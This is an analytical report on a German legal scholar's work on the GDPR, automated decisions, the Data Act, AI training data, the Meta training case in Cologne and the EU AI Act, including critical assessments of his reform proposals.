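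He writes that the second part follows criteria from the SCHUFA judgment. The first part is meant to exclude outputs that merely prepare or recommend a decision, which seems to conflict with the judgment, since SCHUFA had defended its score as that kind of output. A court might still find that a score "decisively determines" whether someone gets a loan, but the bureau would have a new argument. The requirement of a lasting effect raises a similar problem, because a person can usually apply elsewhere after one refusal, even if the next bank uses the same score.

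Paal has also examined how Article 22 relates to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, in articles with Jakob Hüger (2024) and Lucas Schulz (2025). The AI Act classes as high-risk most systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many used in recruitment. Paal argues, and the study repeats, that companies must satisfy both sets of rules. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, while Article 22 protects the individual applicant. A bank could have a trained employee supervising its system and still violate Article 22 if that employee approves every result without looking at the case.

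Paal accepts this double protection in principle but considers it a heavy burden on companies. He wants the EU's data protection authorities and its AI Office to issue joint guidelines. Until then, he advises companies to extend their GDPR data protection impact assessments to cover the risk management that the AI Act requires.

He would also keep some advance information but rely less on long notices and more on explanations after the decision, for example by showing a rejected applicant which different input would have changed the result. The Court of Justice suggested something similar in February 2025, in an Austrian case about a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a cheap contract. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the credit bureau had used her data, and thought that showing the effect of different data might suffice. This is one of Paal's more convincing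 ideas because an applicant can act on such an explanation, although it does not reveal whether the system treats whole groups unfairly.

### Reforming the GDPR

In early 2026, Paal set out his ideas on balancing data protection and data use in a 35-page article, and his study for the chamber of commerce draws on it throughout. The study includes a declaration that he prepared it independently and impartially. The chamber, whose members are businesses that must comply with the GDPR, asked him how data law could enable companies to develop and use AI.

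Paal's main complaint is that many authorities and courts take a "zero-risk" approach, treating personal data as dangerous in itself and trying to minimise its use however small the actual risk. He argues that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, research and access to information as well as personal data, and allows proportionate limits on rights. The GDPR's fourth recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, also requires data protection to be balanced against other rights. The regulation's first article names two aims, the protection of individuals and the free movement of data, and Paal thinks the second has been neglected.

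#### Risk as a general principle

Few lawyers would dispute that data protection is not absolute, but they disagree about which of its rules should depend on risk. Today a sports club with a mailing list and a company that trades in millions of profiles both need a legal ground for using personal data, and both must answer requests for access. Risk mainly affects the precautions they take, such as security measures and impact assessments. Paal would add a paragraph to Article 5, which sets out the GDPR's basic principles, so that authorities and courts apply all its requirements in proportion to the likelihood and severity of harm.

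The EU's data protection authorities took the opposite view in 2014, while the GDPR was still under negotiation. They accepted that precautions could vary with risk but insisted that people's rights should not. Paal relies on a statement by the Council of the EU from April 2016, which described the risk-based approach as a principle for all the duties of those who process data. The statement supports his view, since answering a request for access is one of those duties, but it does not show that lawmakers wanted the basic principles to weaken when the risk is low.

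His approach would spare small organisations pointless work, but it would also make the law less predictable. Companies would assess their own risk first, and those with the best lawyers would probably be most able to justify a low rating. Paal names legal uncertainty as one of the greatest obstacles to innovation, so his reform would need clear official risk categories to avoid adding to it. He acknowledges that the authorities have not yet agreed on these categories.

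#### An innovation mandate and new powers for the Commission

Paal also wants the GDPR to name innovation, digital development and competitiveness as aims equal in rank to data protection. Authorities would have to report on what they had done to further these aims. The recital that calls for a "high" level of protection would call for an "appropriate" one instead. He presents these changes as restoring a balance that the Charter already requires, without lowering protection. That is hard to accept for the change to the recital, which is meant to stop courts from reading "high" as an instruction to maximise protection.

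He points to the United Kingdom, where a 2025 statute requires the data protection authority to consider innovation and competition. As he notes, British law ranks this duty below data protection, but his own draft would go further.

Paal's most far-reaching proposal is to give the European Commission the power to interpret the GDPR, through implementing decisions that companies could challenge in court. Currently, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issues guidelines. Paal believes that the authorities compete to take the strictest position and that nobody is clearly responsible for the result. Better judicial review would be a gain, but EU law requires independent supervision of data protection, and the Commission is a political body that also promotes European industry.

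He bases his economic case on the Danish government's estimate that the GDPR costs Danish companies about two billion euros a year, and on research by Jia and colleagues, who found that American venture capital investment in Europe fell by more than 20 percent after the regulation took effect. These figures suggest that the GDPR is expensive, but they do not show how much of the cost comes from the overly strict interpretation he wants to change, and they leave out the value of the protection. He assumes comparable costs for the Munich region without measuring them.

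#### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026. The GDPR part was still under negotiation in June 2026, when Paal completed his study. He sees the package as a first step and wants deeper changes to follow from the "Digital Fitness Check", the Commission's wider review of how the EU's digital laws work together. The German government had proposed a similar two-stage reform in October 2025.

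One of the most disputed changes is to the definition of personal data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on comments that an EU banking authority had passed to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of the writers' names. Under the ruling, such data may be personal for the authority, which can match the codes to names, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of matching them. The Commission wants to put this relative definition into the GDPR. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor firmly rejected the text because, in their view, it went beyond the judgment and would narrow the law considerably.

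Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose lawsuits ended two agreements on data transfers to the United States, opposes the change for similar reasons. He and his organisation noyb argue that if the law depends on what each company can do with its data, people will not know which companies they have rights against. They also object to restricting access requests, which employees and journalists use in disputes, and expect large technology companies to benefit more than small European firms.

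Paal supports the relative definition but concedes part of the criticism. He finds the Commission's wording too subjective and would replace "cannot" identify someone with "is not in a position" to do so, though ordinary readers may struggle to see the difference. Under his other, more substantial correction, passing coded data to someone who can identify the people behind it would count as processing personal data, so the sender would need a legal ground. This would close an obvious loophole but would not help people who don't know which companies hold the coded data.

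He also expects resistance from the authorities to weaken the effect of any new wording, so he considers who interprets the GDPR decisive. The critics also think this matters, but because they see independent authorities as the main check on a weaker text.

### Conflicts with the Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products such as cars and machines a right to the data these products generate. Manufacturers have to design new products so that this data is accessible, but the GDPR requires them to design products that collect and share no more personal data than necessary.

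The Data Act and the GDPR can conflict when an employer asks a manufacturer for data from a company car. The employer is the user under the Data Act, but the data also reveals where and when employees drove. The Data Act does not itself provide a legal ground for handing over the employees' data, so the employer needs one under the GDPR. Paal argues that usually only a legitimate interest could provide that ground, which requires weighing interests case by case. The manufacturer risks penalties under the Data Act if it wrongly refuses the request and a fine under the GDPR if it wrongly agrees.

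The Data Act gives the GDPR priority in a conflict, but this settles little in practice because the manufacturer still has to work out whether there is one. Paal wants to make it easier to anonymise data before sharing it. Anonymising personal data counts as processing and so needs a legal ground, which he calls paradoxical. He suggests treating anonymisation as an alternative to deletion that the GDPR already permits. This would work well for data about engine wear, but location data is much harder to anonymise because a few regular journeys can identify a driver.

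In 2025 he told TUM that Europe should first see what works in new laws such as the Data Act and correct them afterwards. His proposals for this conflict largely follow that advice, leaving the Data Act almost unchanged and concentrating on official guidance and changes to the older GDPR.

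## AI: training data, the AI Act and global governance

Paal began writing about AI and data protection before chatbots made the subject popular. He spoke about it at a Freiburg conference on responsible AI in June 2020, published a German version the same year, and turned the talk into a chapter for a Cambridge University Press handbook in 2022. The chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law*, argues that AI can conflict with almost all of the GDPR's principles, mainly because the drafters paid too little attention to AI. Much of his later work on AI deals with particular cases of this conflict.

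### Machine learning and the principles of the GDPR

A machine learning system finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its developers usually want as much data as they can get, and they may find out only later what else the system can do. But the GDPR requires an organisation to choose a purpose first, collect only the data it needs for that purpose, and keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

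Paal finds the limits on the amount and storage of data particularly hard to reconcile with AI. If a developer cannot say in advance what a system will do, nobody can judge which data it needs.

Purpose limitation also complicates AI training. On Paal's reading, a railway company that wants to train a chatbot on letters it collected to handle complaints must show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one and have a legal ground for the training. He warns that a strict compatibility test would leave no legally safe way to use AI, and he advises organisations to name AI as a purpose when they collect data. The company can do that for future letters but not for those it already holds. "AI" may also be too vague, since Paal himself considers "IT security" too abstract a purpose for valid consent.

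Organisations must also explain in plain language what they do with personal data, but even the developers of a neural network often cannot trace how it reached a result. Where an analysis turns non-personal data into personal data, Paal would let the organisation give general information, such as the source of the dataset. In 2022 he rejected a right to a detailed explanation of an automated decision. The Court of Justice went further in the Austrian mobile phone case of 2025. Paal's 2026 reform proposals favour explanations that an applicant can act on.

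On accuracy, Paal distinguishes a system's input data from its output, which he regards as usually just a forecast. Treating output as a forecast works for credit scores but less well for chatbots. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to the data protection authority that ChatGPT had described him as the murderer of his own children. Calling this false statement about the past a forecast would not help him.

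Paal doubted that anyone could carry out a proper data protection impact assessment for systems that keep learning after their release, because they develop "more or less unpredictably". Most large language models instead learn in planned training runs and then stay fixed until the next version. Their developers can examine the data and many of the risks beforehand, although they cannot foresee every use.

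#### Ways out of the conflict

Developers can avoid the GDPR if they use only anonymous data. Paal is sceptical that they can fully anonymise large data sets, because better analysis and more background data make it easier to re-identify people. Synthetic data, which imitates the patterns of a real data set, carries a similar risk if someone can trace it back to the original people. Paal also suggested that replacing names with codes could take some processing outside the GDPR. The Court of Justice's 2025 Deloitte ruling supports this only for recipients who cannot match the codes to names.

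Since these techniques do not solve the problem, Paal proposed two changes to the law. A general clause whose requirements depend on risk would partly replace the rule that forbids all processing without a legal ground. He would also create a separate legal ground for AI, with conditions that vary by sector. His 2026 proposal to make risk a general principle of the GDPR develops the first idea.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection* (2022), the chapter before Paal's in the handbook, supports part of this approach. It recommends looking at how an AI system behaves, what risks it creates and which fundamental rights it affects. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025) identifies much the same points of friction as Paal, including purpose limitation and data minimisation.

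His claim that the law overlooked AI is more debatable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI* points out that lawmakers created data protection law in the 1960s and 1970s in response to computers and the idea of future "thinking machines". They were thinking about automation from the start, though hardly about systems that learn from a large part of the public internet.

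### Training on publicly available data

Developers train large language models on web pages that mention millions of people with whom they have had no dealings. In a 2024 article and an English chapter in *AI Governance and Liability in Europe* (2025), Paal examined how the GDPR applies to this practice.

The developer first needs a legal ground. In his 2022 chapter, Paal concluded that only consent and legitimate interests matter much in practice for AI. He called the requirements for consent more fictional than practicable, since people rarely read privacy notices and often have no real alternative to accepting them. A developer who copies web pages cannot ask the people named on them for consent, so legitimate interests are usually the only ground left.

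A developer who relies on this ground must show that the training is necessary and must weigh the interests on both sides. Paal complained in 2022 that the GDPR gives almost no guidance on how to weigh them. The European Data Protection Board gave some in December 2024, when it told authorities to consider, among other things, whether people could reasonably expect the training and what the developer does to reduce the harm, such as by removing identifying details or letting people object.

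Sensitive data is a bigger obstacle. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data on matters such as health, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not one. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. Paal expects the ban to cover more and more data, because AI can infer sensitive facts from information that looks harmless.

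In 2022 Paal raised the possibility of a new exception for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. It also proposed to state in the GDPR that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for AI development.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a finished model still contains personal data. In TUM's *Shaping technology development with legal frameworks* (2025), Paal raised the related question of whether a model's output is personal data or "only probability values". Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board answered that it depends on the model, since some can reproduce parts of their training data. If a model does contain personal data, people may be able to demand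 that the data be deleted. Paal doubted in 2022 that developers could delete data they had already used in training.

### The Cologne decision on Meta

In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. Users could object. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction. It argued that Meta needed users' consent, especially since the posts would include sensitive data. It also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent.

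The court refused the injunction on 23 May 2025, after the summary examination usual in urgent cases. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its AI and saw no less intrusive method that would work equally well, because training needs more data than anyone can reliably anonymise.

In weighing the interests, the judges gave Meta credit for using only public posts, which search engines could also find, and for removing direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users could also object or make their posts private. The court saw no breach of the Digital Markets Act, because Meta did not link a particular person's data from the two services. The Irish data protection authority, which is mainly responsible for Meta, had also decided not to stop the training.

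The court's treatment of sensitive data is the most doubtful part of the decision. The exception for data that people have made public can apply when a user writes publicly about her own illness, but not when she writes about a friend's, because the friend did not publish the information. Drawing on the Court of Justice's case law about search engines, the court held that in such cases the ban on processing sensitive data takes effect only once the friend asks Meta to remove the data.

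This solution is practical because Meta cannot check every post for remarks about third parties. But the friend may not know about the post, and by the time she finds it, Meta may already have trained a model on it. A developer cannot remove one post's influence from a model as easily as a search engine can remove a link. The Court of Justice also took a stricter line in a 2023 case about Meta, holding that a single sensitive item can bring a whole data set under Article 9 if the company collects the data together.

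Paal published an eight-page comment on the decision in the data protection journal *RDV*. His list of publications gives its subject as AI training with sensitive data under Article 9. He spoke about international data governance at Meta's event in October 2025, but no public record connects the talk with the comment.

The decision allowed Meta to start on time. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who had considered issuing an urgent order, dropped the plan a few days later in favour of a uniform European approach. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent. Neither ruling binds courts that hear a full case, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of Article 9 for the whole EU.

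### A language model for the courts

Training a language model on court files raises harder questions than training it on public posts, because witnesses and parties to a divorce do not choose to have their personal details recorded. *Training eines Sprachmodells in der Justiz* (Paal and Radtke, 2026) examines the copyright and data protection requirements for training a language model for the justice system. The 204-page book is free to read online.

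It probably grew out of a joint project of Bavaria, North Rhine-Westphalia, the University of Cologne and TUM, although Paal names no client in his list. According to North Rhine-Westphalia's justice ministry, the four have a contract to build a working prototype of a language model for the courts and write a final report. Both states supply legal data for training, which they first anonymise with a tool from Bavaria.

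Unlike Meta, a justice ministry generally needs a basis in legislation, because the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks. Anonymisation can take the training itself outside the GDPR, but removing names may not be enough, because readers of a judgment about the mayor of a small town will often recognise the mayor anyway.

Copyright adds separate limits. German law does not protect court decisions, but it can protect lawyers' briefs, expert reports and the legal commentaries that judges rely on. Developers may copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, unless the owner of an online work has reserved the rights in machine-readable form. Research organisations have wider permission.

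Radtke (2025), in *Das Urheberrecht als (KI‑)Innovationsbremse in der Rechtswissenschaft*, shows how this affects legal scholars. Training a language model and using it to evaluate texts both involve copying, so copyright also indirectly controls the analysis. He worries that this may slow innovation, especially because ownership of the rights in Germany is so concentrated that a few publishers could decide which models learn from the standard works. However, those publishers pay for works that a model could partly replace.

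In November 2025, a Munich court strengthened rights holders' position by ruling against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, because OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The court held that the legal permission for automated analysis does not cover this kind of storage. A dispute between a Hungarian press publisher and Google went to the Court of Justice the same year. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), it was the first groundbreaking AI copyright case to do so.

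### Applying the AI Act

The AI Act works differently from the GDPR. Its core follows the EU's product safety rules, as *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. It mainly places duties on those who make and use AI systems, and makers must check risky systems before putting them on the market.

Paal has co-written two practical guides to AI law. He wrote the paper *Step-by-Step Application of the EU AI Act* with Jiawei Zhang and lists it among his teaching materials. *KI-Recht international* (2025) is a 205-page compliance guide for companies that operate in several countries, written with Lothar Determann, a lawyer who also writes on data privacy law.

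Under the AI Act, the organisation that develops a language model system for the courts, or has one developed and puts it into service under its own name, is the "provider" and has the most duties. This could be a justice ministry. A court that uses the system is a "deployer".

The next step is to determine the system's risk category, which depends on its task. A system that helps judges research and interpret facts and law is normally high-risk, but one that only anonymises judgments is not. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The court must then assign competent people to oversee the system. If the developers build on a general-purpose model, the company behind that model must, among other things, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

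Some of these duties do not apply yet. According to Law & More's *EU AI Act*, the bans and the rules for general-purpose models are in force, but the AI Omnibus of July 2026 postponed those for high-risk systems. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the AI Act, such as those in the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category only in May 2026, as LexBlog reports, so developers have had little official help in classifying their systems.

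### Global governance

In 2026 Paal published "A Three-Layered Framework", a 39-page article addressed to policymakers worldwide, in the *Columbia Journal of European Law*. His publication list shows no co-author for the article.

In the 2022 chapter, he had already compared three approaches to data protection. American law concentrates on harmful effects, Chinese law allows far-reaching data processing and surveillance, and the GDPR forbids processing unless a legal ground permits it. He would like an international framework with its own rules for AI, but he considers worldwide harmonisation unrealistic for now. He therefore wants the EU to find a better balance at home and offer an attractive alternative to the American and Chinese models.

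Paal also warned that powerful companies can act as "substitute legislators" when everyone else has to follow their technical standards. The GDPR has no specific tool against this, so he looks to competition law, as he did in his work on search engines.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) puts more emphasis on institutions. Hadfield argues that most work on AI governance focuses on which rules to adopt and neglects the systems that produce and enforce them. Her examples include registers for the most advanced models and for autonomous AI agents. Paal's chapter relied more on codes of conduct, certificates and technical standards. These can improve how known companies behave, but a government cannot use them to find out who is developing a powerful model or which agents are active.

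### Whether Europe needs more AI laws

Paal prefers to involve lawyers early and is cautious about adding new EU laws. In 2025 he advised seeing what works in the AI Act and the Data Act before correcting anything. He told TUM that member states, authorities and courts still had to put both into practice. He also wants the law to protect fundamental rights and make innovation possible, and gave medical research as an example, since analysing large amounts of patient data can benefit everyone.

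Some critics want fewer AI rules or a delay in applying them. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance*, published by the National Taxpayers Union, an American advocacy group, also names Siemens and the German AI Association as critics of the EU's approach. It contrasts that approach with Britain's, under which existing regulators apply general principles in their own fields.

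The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* is closer to Paal. It finds that standards and guidelines are arriving slowly, and proposes simplifying the AI Act without weakening the protection it provides.

Others want stricter rules or oppose any delay. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions protested in November 2025 against the Commission's plans to loosen EU digital laws. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. Paal does not appear to have written about catastrophic or extinction risk from AI.

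His advice to wait makes sense for duties that companies and authorities have barely begun to apply. It is less convincing where damage would be hard to undo, which was Paal's own reason for recommending precautionary rules for search engines and social networks in 2018. Germany had no suitable rules for intermediaries then, whereas the EU already has an AI Act. But because the high-risk rules have been postponed, Europe will not begin to learn how well they work until December 2027.
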